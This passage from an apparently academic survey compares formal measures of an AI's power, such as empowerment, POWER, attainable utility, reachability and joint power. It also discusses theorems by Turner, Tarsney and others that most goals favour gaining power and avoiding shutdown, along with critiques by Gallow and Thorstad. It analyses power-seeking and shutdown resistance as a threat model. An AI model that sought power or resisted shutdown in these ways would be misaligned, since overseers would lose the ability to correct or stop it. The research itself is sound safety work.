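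| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent uniform reward for each door | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reward of 1 for one door chosen at random | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Independent uniform reward for each of the 36 squares | 0.97 | 0.90 |

When each square has its own reward, the key increases the AI's POWER by only 0.07, compared with 0.30 before, although the key and the doors work as they did. If the goals give all nine squares behind a door the same reward, POWER returns to 0.80 with the key and 0.50 without it, even though the model still records the AI's position. Thorstad uses a similar sensitivity to challenge theorems about which actions most goals favor, replacing a single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states.

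The AI's POWER of 0.90 without the key comes entirely from its ability to choose where to stand. Measuring its control over the rest of the world therefore requires goals that don't depend on the AI's own position.

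## Measuring what can happen, whoever brings it about

Empowerment, POWER and attainable utility all depend on what one particular agent could do. A formula can avoid singling out an agent by forecasting what will actually happen or by varying everyone's choices at once. It can also treat the whole scene as a physical system and measure the range of paths that system might take.

### Twenty billion questions

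The forecasting approach goes back to Armstrong's 2012 blog post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which called it "Twenty (million) questions". To quantify how much an AI changes the world, Armstrong suggested tracking a huge number of unrelated quantities, such as every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. If turning on the AI makes little difference to any of them, its impact is probably small.

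Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give a formula. The signal that turns on the AI travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of being lost on the way. X is the event that it arrives, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Comparing exact worlds would be useless, because a world with a running AI in it has no chance of occurring if the AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore treat two worlds as the same if all the chosen variables have the same values in both. They then look for the combination of values whose probability changes most:

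$$R=\max_{w}\ \big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

Here V_w is the list of values in world w. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The definitions can be crude. For instance, the closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even in a world where the exchange no longer exists. But designers have to leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, because it depends on whether the AI is on.

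Only predictable effects count. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then tips a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this a high impact, since any number of small events could have had the same effect. In the comments on the 2012 post, one commenter objected that even a transistor firing differently would eventually have large effects around the world. Another replied that the AI's beliefs are what matter, and that moving a few electrons hardly changes the probability the AI gives to any particular event.

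Later, in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong described the measure as a difference in the expected values of the variables, which can give a very different result. Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the AI makes one of them certain to be yes. Each combination of values had a probability of about one in a million. Half of these probabilities double and the other half fall to zero, so R is about one in a million, although the expected value of one variable has risen from 0.5 to 1. Adding up the sizes of these changes over all combinations, as suggested in the 2012 post, gives 1 out of a possible 2.

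Some changes also don't show up in expected values. Suppose two shops are each open on half of all days, chosen at random. Without the AI, they are always open on the same days, but with it, exactly one is open each day. Neither shop's expected value changes, but R is 0.5.

In the hall with four doors, let the variables be whether each door is open. Without the AI, the person would pick up the key and open door two. If the AI takes the key and opens door two itself, every variable has the value it would have had anyway, and R is 0. If it opens door three, R is 1. Suppose instead that the person would have chosen a door at random. R is then 0.75 if the AI is certain to open door three, but 0 if the AI also chooses at random. The AI has complete control over the doors in all these cases.

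The measure therefore doesn't register a capability that the AI never uses. An AI that secretly copies the key and keeps the copy in a drawer scores 0, unless the drawer's contents are among the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with millions or billions of variables, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They add that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values, so the measure is meant to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes. The 2012 post likewise concedes that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos and leave GDP roughly unchanged.

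Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest replacing the variables with a large set of utility functions and checking how much turning on the AI changes the expected value of each. This calculation differs from the one for attainable utility only in that attainable utility takes a maximum over the AI's policies. For the goal "door three is open", the AI's attainable utility rises from 0 to 9 when it gets the key, whereas the expected value rises only if somebody becomes more likely to open door three.

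Another proposal in the same paper measures how hard the AI's presence is to detect. An observer collects data about the world, perhaps 50 years later, until the evidence favors either the AI having been on or it having been off by ten to one. The less data the observer needs, the greater the impact. The paper's formula gives the amount of data, so anyone using it as a penalty would need to reverse it. This measure again doesn't vary anyone's choices, and if the AI opened the same door the person would have opened, fingerprints might be the only evidence that it had been on.

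These measures refer to the AI only in the comparison with a world where it is off, and they count a change regardless of who causes it. R is 1 whether the AI opens door three itself, persuades the person to open it, or builds a machine that does.

### Joint power

To calculate joint power, one can take the formula for POWER and let the maximum range over everybody's policies:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{joint}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}V_R^{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}(s)-R(s)\right]$$

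With independent uniform rewards, this is 4/5 no matter who has the key. While the key is still on the table, it is 0.79 at γ = 0.9 and rises toward 4/5 as γ approaches 1. Transferring control from the person to the AI, the main concern of a theory of power-seeking, does not change the number.

Joint power does change when possibilities appear or disappear. If the AI drops the key down a drain, so that nobody can ever open a door, joint power falls to 1/2. If the AI works out how to open a fifth door, joint power rises to 5/6, even if the AI never opens that door. Joint power thus includes unused capabilities, which twenty billion questions leaves out. But the rise to 5/6 doesn't help the person if only the AI can open the fifth door. Joint power is also 1/2 once any door is open, whether the person opened the one they wanted or the AI opened one they dreaded.

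The same change works for empowerment. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define joint empowerment as

$$\mathcal E^{J}(s_t)=\max_{\boldsymbol\omega}\ I(\mathbf a_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

where **a**ₜ is the list of all the agents' actions and **ω** the joint policy for choosing them. They describe it as the empowerment of the group as if it were a single organism.

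Joint empowerment is at least as large as any single member's, because the other members' actions count as part of the message instead of as noise. In the earlier case where the AI took the key half of the time and then opened a door at random, the person had only 0.45 bits of empowerment over the doors. Over the same two steps, the joint empowerment of the person and the AI is 2 bits.

Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted to train teams of agents that respond to one another and don't rely on their partners' habits. They added joint empowerment to the reward in a simulation where several particles had to cover separate landmarks, and the particles earned higher average returns. Joint empowerment also took less computation than computing the influence between every pair of agents, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents.

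A joint measure of power is best suited to a cooperative team. Among rivals, it measures what they could do with a level of cooperation that will never happen. For example, the guards and inmates of a prison could together empty it this afternoon, so their joint power includes that outcome, and it would still include it if the inmates locked up the guards.

Joint power also doesn't depend on whether one party obeys another. If the person calls out a door number and the AI has the key, joint empowerment is 2 bits whether the AI complies or ignores the call. Van der Heiden and colleagues have a separate measure, transfer empowerment, for the most information that one agent's action could carry into another agent's next action. From the person to the AI, this is 2 bits if the AI complies and 0 if it ignores the person. Transfer empowerment is doubly indexical because its definition must name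 both the agent who influences and the agent who is influenced.

Joint power doesn't single out any agent, but it requires a list of everything that can choose. In Armstrong's gridworld, the result depended on whether the second robot counted as an agent or as a machine with a fixed program. Anyone using joint power has to decide whether each thermostat, company and piece of software in the model counts as an agent.

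### The range of paths open to a physical system

Physics offers a way to avoid the list of agents. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, consider all the paths that a system might take over the next τ seconds and measure how widely the probability is spread over them. They call this the causal path entropy:

$$S_c(X,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\ln \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal D x(t)$$

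X is the present state, x(t) is a path that starts there, and the integral adds up all such paths. The constant k_B only sets the units. Wissner-Gross and Freer then imagine a force that pushes the system towards states with more path entropy:

$$F(X_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

T_c determines how strong the push is. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, such a force moved a particle to the middle of its box, far from the walls. When it acted on a cart with a hanging pole, the cart swung the pole up and balanced it, a position from which the pole can easily go anywhere. In a third simulation, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc stuck inside. In a fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach. They compared these last two results with tool use and cooperation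 in animals, and suggested that path entropy might provide a physical definition of wealth.

In *Comment*, the physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013) disputes that the formula can produce this behavior. He points out that if time passes in steps and each state contains all the information relevant to the next one, path entropy is the sum of the entropies added at each step. If the random noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is, so path entropy is the same from every starting state and the force is zero.

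For example, a person might wander along a corridor by tossing a coin, stepping right on heads and left on tails, but staying put if a wall is in the way. Ten tosses produce 1,024 equally likely paths, or 10 bits, whether the person starts in the middle or at the end. A hole in the floor that the person can't climb out of would change this, because paths stop branching once they reach the hole.

Absorbing walls would work like the hole, but Kappen notes that the walls in the original simulations are elastic. Making the time steps infinitely short doesn't help either, because the entropy then becomes infinite. One could measure it relative to some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, though not the particle or the pole. In another reply, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*,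 Canessa (2013) says that the main relations had already appeared in Canessa's earlier work, and calls the claim about maximizing the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

Even if the physics can be repaired, path entropy is a poor measure of power, because it counts variety that nobody controls. If the person always opens door two, path entropy in the hall is 0 bits, because there is only one possible path. It is also 0 if the AI has the key and always opens door three. It is 2 bits if either of them chooses at random, or if there is no key and a random mechanism opens one of the doors. If the person always tries door two with the unreliable key, path entropy is 1.36 bits, and it rises as the key becomes less reliable.

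Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, separates empowerment into the variety of outcomes and their controllability. In the formula H(S) − H(S|A), the first term is the total variety, and the second is the part that the agent's actions don't explain. Path entropy has no second term, so it measures only variety. Kiefer also reports that one generalized form of empowerment, in which an agent acts only at the first step, corresponds to a controlled version of causal entropic forcing, where the control comes from adding an agent.

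*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes a related idea, the maximum occupancy principle, in which agents try to follow as many different paths of actions and resulting states as possible. At each step, the agent's reward is αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s,A), where H is entropy and α and β are weights. This formula adds the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known, which empowerment subtracts. With both weights at 1, choosing evenly among the doors gives a reward of 2 bits with a reliable key and 3.36 bits with the unreliable one.

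Accounts of causal path entropy also tend to reintroduce agents. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure variety over the whole system, but they apply their force only to selected parts, such as the cart and not the pole. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) goes further and describes path entropy as the diversity of future options "available to an agent". That wording suggests an indexical measure, although the formula still doesn't distinguish what an agent can choose from what happens to it by chance.

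### Why relative reachability is indexical

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor for slow routes. With γ_r at 1, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state s′ and averages the losses over all states:

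$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues introduced the average because checking only whether the agent can return to the baseline state doesn't distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, since both make a return impossible. In one of their gridworlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can't restore the exact starting position whether it pushes the box to the side or into a corner. But a box in a corner stays there, so many more states become unreachable, and relative reachability is higher.

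The list of states does not refer to the agent's point of view. The definition still depends on the agent because "reachable" means reachable by that agent's best policy. Krakovna and colleagues treat the actions of others as part of the environment.

In the hall, suppose γ_r = 1 and the person always opens door two. When the AI has the key, it can reach the current state and all four outcomes. When the person has the key, the AI can reach only the current state and door two. If the baseline is "the AI has the key" and the AI hands it over, it loses access to four of the seven states, so relative reachability is 4/7. If the baseline is "the person has the key" and the AI takes it, it loses access only to the baseline state, which gives 1/7. The three doors it gains don't change the result, because the formula includes only losses.

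The measure becomes world-centric if the maximum is taken over both parties' policies instead of the AI's alone. It then equals 1/7 in both directions, because the AI and the person can together open any door either way. The measure over the AI's policies alone also falls from 4/7 to 1/7 if the person will open whichever door the AI requests.

Krakovna and colleagues show that attainable utility has almost the same structure as relative reachability. If each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state, the attainable utilities are essentially reachabilities. The main remaining difference is that relative reachability counts only losses, while their version of the attainable utility measure counts both gains and losses. This difference matters a great deal once a second agent can act for the first.

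### The measures side by side

For each measure, the table shows whose choices the formula varies, how the others behave, and what counts as an outcome. The last column shows the result when the person has the key, followed by an arrow and the result when the AI has it. The person always opens door two. Results for indexical measures are the AI's unless the table lists someone else. POWER uses independent uniform rewards, and attainable utility uses γ = 0.9.

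| Measure | Whose choices vary | How the others behave | What counts as an outcome | Result in the hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment, original | The named agent's | As forecast, averaged | The agent's sensor readings | 0 → 2 bits |
| Empowerment over states | The named agent's | As forecast, averaged | States of the world | 0 → 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | Nobody's; the named agent follows its actual policy | As they actually do | Later states, as the agent's records describe them | 0 → between 0 and 2 bits |
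| Transfer empowerment | The influencing agent's | The influenced agent follows its own policy | The influenced agent's next action | Person to AI, when the AI has the key: 2 bits if it obeys, 0 if it ignores the person |
| Maximum occupancy, one step | The named agent's | As forecast | The agent's actions and the next states | 0 → 2 bits |
| POWER | The named agent's | Fixed reactions | States, valued by many goals | 1/2 → 4/5 |
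| POWER for imperfect agents | Nobody's; the agent follows the policy it would use for each goal | Fixed reactions | States, valued by many goals | 1/2 → up to 4/5 |
| Attainable utility | The named agent's | Fixed reactions | Reward for one goal | "Door three is open": 0 → 9 |
| Tarsney's ranking | The named agent's | Included in the probabilities | Probability distributions over outcomes | Less → more, with no number |
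| Group power in game theory | The named group's | Anything, including the worst case | Whatever the analyst lists | AI alone: can't settle the door → can settle it |
| Relative reachability | The named agent's | Fixed reactions | States the agent can no longer reach | 1/7 if the AI takes the key, 4/7 if it gives it up |
| Twenty billion questions | Nobody's | As forecast | Values of many world variables | 0 if door two still opens, 1 if the AI is certain to open another |
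| Joint power | Everyone's | There are no others | States, valued by many goals | 4/5 → 4/5 |
| Joint empowerment | Everyone's | There are no others | States of the world | 2 → 2 bits |
| Causal path entropy | Nobody's | As forecast, with noise | Paths of the whole system | 0 → 0 bits if the AI is predictable, 2 if it chooses at random |

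## Proving that most goals favour more power

Taking the key increases the AI's POWER, but some goals give the AI no reason to take it. To predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do, one needs to know how many goals make the power-increasing action best. Turner and colleagues take one reward function at a time, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many rearrangements favor each action.

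### Counting rearranged rewards

Their main example is a graph with eight states, which one can picture as a building. The agent starts in a lobby, where it can go left, go right or shut itself down permanently. The left entrance leads to the room and balcony described earlier. The agent can stay in the room but not on the balcony. The right entrance leads to two adjoining rooms, and the agent can stay in either. It can never go back to the lobby or to an entrance.

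The right side contains a relabeled copy of the left side. If we rename the left entrance as the right entrance, the left room as the first right room, and the balcony as the second right room, every route on the left becomes a route on the right. The reverse is not true, because the agent can stay in the second right room but not on the balcony.

This is enough to prove that going right can't lose the count against going left. Take any reward function R that makes left strictly better than right. Create a new reward function, R′, by swapping the rewards of the two entrances, those of the left room and the first right room, and those of the balcony and the second right room. Then

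$$V_{R'}(\text{right})\ \ge\ V_R(\text{left})\ >\ V_R(\text{right})\ \ge\ V_{R'}(\text{left})$$

where V is the value of the best route on that side. The first inequality holds because the best route on the left has a mirror image on the right, which earns under R′ what the original earned under R. The last holds because any route on the left earns under R′ what its mirror image on the right earned under R, and that can't exceed the best route on the right. So R′ makes right strictly better. Swapping again restores R, so two different reward functions never turn into the same R′. Every vote for left therefore has its own matching vote for right.

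Because there is an additional option on the right, a goal and its mirror image can both favour going right. Suppose the balcony has a reward of 1, the first right room 0.6 and everything else 0. A patient agent can be on the balcony only half of the time, so it prefers to go right and collect 0.6 at every step. After the swap, the second right room has the reward of 1, and the agent still goes right.

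"Most" here means only that, among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left, so a tie is possible. For example, if one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, there are eight arrangements. Three favour left, three favour right, one favours shutdown, and one puts the reward in the lobby, so the choice makes no difference. If the rewards are independent and uniform, however, right has a clear lead. For a very patient agent, going right is best for 47% of goals, going left for 29% and shutdown for 24%.

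### The general results and their conditions

Turner and colleagues extend this argument to any finite MDP and to probability distributions over goals, where they rearrange which states get which rewards throughout the distribution. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into a subset of the first.

Proposition 6.6 shows that state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ under most distributions of bounded rewards, whatever the discount factor, if the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of those available from s′. The copy can leave out any visit distribution from s′ that is never the only best choice for any goal, such as the one for alternating forever between the two right rooms. The POWER values calculated earlier for independent uniform rewards fit this result, with the first right room highest,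 then the left room, then shutdown.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, where the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. It has two parts, each with its own condition:

- If the agent can't return to its present state after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER on average under most distributions of goals.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by choosing one of these actions (or an equivalent one) now, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal under most distributions of goals.

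Both parts apply to the key on the table if the person would always open door two. Only one future can then follow if the AI leaves the key, while four can follow if it takes the key. Swapping "the AI has the key" with "the person has the key" turns that one future into one of the four. With independent uniform rewards, a very patient AI takes the key for about 7/8 of goals. The exceptions are half of the goals that rank door two highest, for which the AI slightly prefers that the person hold the key.

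If the person would open a door at random, the proposition no longer applies, although taking the key still looks attractive. Leaving the key then leads to an even mixture of the four doors. The sets contain only deterministic policies, so no option that follows taking the key is a copy of that mixture. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry conditions hard to meet.

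The prediction also depends on measuring the AI's own options. If one counts what the AI and the person could do together, the two actions' sets of futures are copies of each other, so the count can't favor either action.

Exact copies of whole sets of routes are rare, so Theorem 6.13 concerns only where the agent ends up. It assumes an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, so the route it takes to get there doesn't matter. A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, such as half in the room and half on the balcony. Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run patterns. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and no state in either set occurs in any other pattern that is uniquely best for some goal. Then, under most distributions of goals, the agent is at least as likely to do best with a pattern in D as with one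 in D′.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. If an agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, most goals are served at least as well by ending up somewhere else. With three such states, the result can't always be a tie. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favor avoiding the ghost.

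The corollary applies to other outcomes besides shutdown. It equally implies that most goals favor ending up somewhere other than behind door three. A robot might still pass through a spot where it would not want to stay, but it can't pass through permanent shutdown, so avoiding shutdown as an ending means avoiding it altogether.

### When gaining power is a detour

An action can lead to more POWER than the alternative and still be optimal for only a minority of goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals.

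An agent starts outside a row of three rooms and can enter the first or go straight to the second. It can stay in any room or move on to the next, but it can't go back. From the first room it can choose among all three rooms, so a very patient agent has a POWER of 3/4 there. From the second room it can choose between two, which gives 2/3. But entering the first room makes sense only if the agent wants to stay there, because going through it to reach either of the others wastes a step.

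POWER is based on the mean value over all goals, while the count of goals is more like a median. For the third of goals that rank the first room highest, entering it gains 1/4 per step on average. For the other two thirds, it causes a single delay, which hardly affects a patient agent's total. The large gains outweigh the small losses in the mean, but the count includes each goal equally, regardless of how much it gains or loses.

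The rooms also show why a copy has to come from swapping pairs of states. Relabelling room two as room one, room three as room two and room one as room three turns the routes that start in room two into some of those that start in room one. But this relabelling is a rotation, so applying it twice doesn't restore the original labels, and the last inequality in the proof fails. Turner and colleagues therefore advise care in concluding that most goals favour an action because it leads to more POWER. That conclusion is better supported at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of endings and one set contains a copy of the other.

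### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney drops discounting and intermediate rewards, and considers only final outcomes. An agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent's power at any point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries available to it at that point.

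Tarsney's "random agent" maximizes expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utilities are drawn from an unknown distribution that meets three conditions: swapping the outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of utilities is, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if every such agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if every such agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if every such agent chooses it with probability 1.

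Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another:

| Relation | What makes one position more powerful | Strongest convergence | Proved in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | It offers all the other position's lotteries and some more | Strict | Proposition 1 |
| Interiority | All the other position's lotteries lie strictly inside its set, away from the boundary | Absolute | Proposition 2 |
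| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabeling the outcomes | Weak | Proposition 3 |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabeling the outcomes | Strict | Proposition 4 |

The hall illustrates the first two. If the person would always open door two, leaving the key gives the AI one lottery, which is also available if it takes the key. A random agent with a single favorite door takes the key with probability 7/8, because it is indifferent when its favorite is door two. If the person would open a door at random, the even lottery lies strictly inside the set of all lotteries over the doors. By taking the key, the AI can then move a little probability from a door it likes less to one it likes more, so it takes the key unless it doesn't care which door opens. This randomness violates Turner and colleagues' copying condition, but it lets Tarsney obtain the strongest possible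 result.

Relabeling weakens the conclusions. Suppose one option leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first option's lottery into one of the second option's two, so the second option has more power by permuted inclusion. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the first option, and any agent with the opposite preference chooses the second. A random agent is equally likely to choose either, so the additional lottery doesn't make the second option more likely to be chosen.

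Permuted interiority rules out ties between the two positions. Some goals make the weaker set of lotteries and its relabeled copy equally attractive. When the copy lies strictly inside the stronger set, these goals favor the stronger set, and so do all goals sufficiently close to them. The agent may still choose the weaker position, for example if the only outcome it cares about is more likely there.

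The results also imply that some agents will take risks to gain power, though how much risk they accept depends on their goals. Suppose the person would open a door at random, and the AI has a probability p of getting caught, its worst outcome, if it tries to take the key. An AI that cares only about opening door three has a 1/4 chance of success if it leaves the key, so it accepts any p below 3/4. An AI that is happy with any door except door three already has a 3/4 chance if it leaves the key, so it accepts only a p below 1/4.

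### Why no complete ranking works

The four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that a better definition of power can't fix this, because no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent for all random agents.

The proof compares a power to prevent outcomes with a power to promote them. Suppose exactly one of four doors will open. One device lets the AI rule out any one door, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. A second device lets the AI raise the probability of one door to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An easy-to-please AI assigns a utility of 1 to three doors and 0 to the fourth. It gets an expected utility of 1 from the first device, by ruling out the bad door, and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please AI assigns a utility of 1 to one door and 0 to the other three. It gets 1/3 from the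 first device and 1/2 from the second.

A distribution of goals made up almost entirely of easy-to-please agents can meet Tarsney's three conditions, and so can one made up almost entirely of hard-to-please agents. Any ranking of the two devices, including a tie, is wrong for at least one of these distributions. With independent uniform utilities, an agent is equally likely to choose either device, and both give an average expected utility of 0.6. This result depends on the uniform distribution, which nobody has shown to describe real AI systems.

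A ranking by POWER may fail to predict the choices of agents whose goals come from a different distribution than the one used to calculate it. Tarsney concludes that a measure of power based only on conceptual analysis will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

The problem largely disappears if an agent could gain almost complete control. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can offer a higher expected utility, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But an agent may not seek it if its prospects are already very good or if the attempt would set back its goals too much. Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less in a world with many strong competitors,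 where seeking power is risky and rules out other options.

### Valuable to have or worth pursuing

Some of these results seem close to true by definition. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, more of it is bound to be useful. That isn't enough reason to expect AI systems to seek power, because free birthday candles are useful in the same sense and nobody expects AI systems to hoard them.

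Tarsney accepts that the proofs of Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but replies that the propositions have real consequences. They imply that agents may accept losses and risks for the sake of power, and they also cover more specific goals, such as survival and free information. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so survival gives it at least the lotteries it would have if it were destroyed. An agent that gains free information can always ignore it, so the information can't shrink its set of lotteries. The case for money and computing power is less secure because it assumes that these help with any goal.

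This reply deals with the charge of triviality, but Gallow also distinguishes between what is valuable to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. Tarsney's results show that power is worth some sacrifice, but not that agents will make the sacrifice actually required. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Turner et al. and Tarsney in effect assume that it means raising expected value.

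Gallow also objects to leaving the agent's actions out of the outcomes. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world. When outcomes include which action led to them, no two actions share an outcome. Gallow samples desires at random, giving every possible world an independent and symmetrically distributed value. In a one-off decision between two actions, each is then equally likely to be the better one.

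In the hall, this means that "take the key and open door three" is no more likely to beat "leave the key" than to lose to it. But the AI can choose a door after it takes the key, which gives it four chances to find something better. Suppose the person would always open door two, outcomes differ according to who opened the door, and all five values are independent with the same distribution. The AI then takes the key with probability 4/5, which is lower than the 7/8 above but still over half. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, as well as biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's desires, but denies that these amount to a bias towards power in the ordinary sense or that they make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligence.

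### Dreamland and the relevance of rearranged goals

Thorstad challenges the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state in the building with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do on the left or the right. Turner and colleagues' own theorem then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

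The effect occurs even when Dreamland is small. With independent uniform rewards and a very patient agent, replacing shutdown with ten states in which the agent can stay raises the share of goals for which that option is optimal from 24% to 76%.

Thorstad sees two possible responses for defenders of the theorem, both unwelcome. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they say that an intelligent agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up the assumption that a count of states predicts behavior, which their argument needs.

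The second response is more plausible, and less damaging than Thorstad suggests. If every goal gives the ten states the same reward, Dreamland's share falls back to 24%. An agent that wants something in the outside world can treat shutdown and Dreamland as the same failure, and has reason to avoid both. But the example does show that the count depends on which differences between states the agent's goals reflect, as POWER does in the model with nine squares behind each door.

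Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals are relevant to an actual agent. Suppose an agent in the building assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 each to the left room and balcony, 1 each to the two right rooms and 0 to everything else. It shuts itself down. Only about 19% of the possible rearrangements of these rewards make shutdown strictly best for a very patient agent. But the agent acts on its own goal, so the other arrangements don't affect what it does.

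The rearranged goals would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most rearrangements criminal without making the person any more dangerous. Upbringing doesn't assign values to actions at random, and Thorstad thinks the same is true of training a capable AI system on reasonably good data.

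Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to specify good rewards. The theorem therefore provides a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal, but it can't show how far training moves the agent from it.

Even a proof that trained agents avoid shutdown would not show that they try to disempower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad observes that resisting shutdown explains why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop but not why it would be dangerous.

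### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument still holds without optimality, as long as the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that its choices change in the right way when its inputs are rearranged.

The simplest example gives Pac-Man three possible outcomes, death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 assigned in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders. In each of these, swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes the agent choose that fruit instead. The four resulting orders are all different, so twice as many orders favour survival as favour death.

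In general, let p(B | θ) be the probability that a procedure with input θ chooses an outcome in the set B. Suppose that whenever the procedure favors A over B, n different rearrangements of its input would make it favor B. If these rearrangements always produce permissible inputs, and never produce the same one twice, then

$$\#\{\theta': p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\ \ge\ n\cdot\#\{\theta': p(A\mid\theta')>p(B\mid\theta')\}$$

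where θ′ ranges over all the permissible rearrangements of θ and # counts them. A larger set of options usually allows more such rearrangements. This adds the quantity that the earlier theorems lacked, because n gives a lower limit on how lopsided the count is.

The result covers any procedure that decides only by the expected utilities of outcomes. It doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses death, but it does cover one that picks an outcome at random, since that procedure avoids death two times out of three. "Tending to seek power" in this sense therefore doesn't imply that an agent wants power or plans to get it.

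The result depends greatly on whether one rearranges rewards among actions or among later outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can start by climbing down a ladder or by choosing one of four other actions. If the rewards belong to these five actions, at least four times as many arrangements favor one of the others as favor climbing down. If the rewards belong to later outcomes, and the player would die without climbing down, most arrangements favor climbing down because it keeps more outcomes available.

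In the same game, whether a training algorithm can be retargeted depends on how capable an agent it can train. The first room contains a key, and a later room contains a sword. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first four rooms, and each kind of item has a different positive reward. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their rewards produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so it can't be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, and will therefore produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world.

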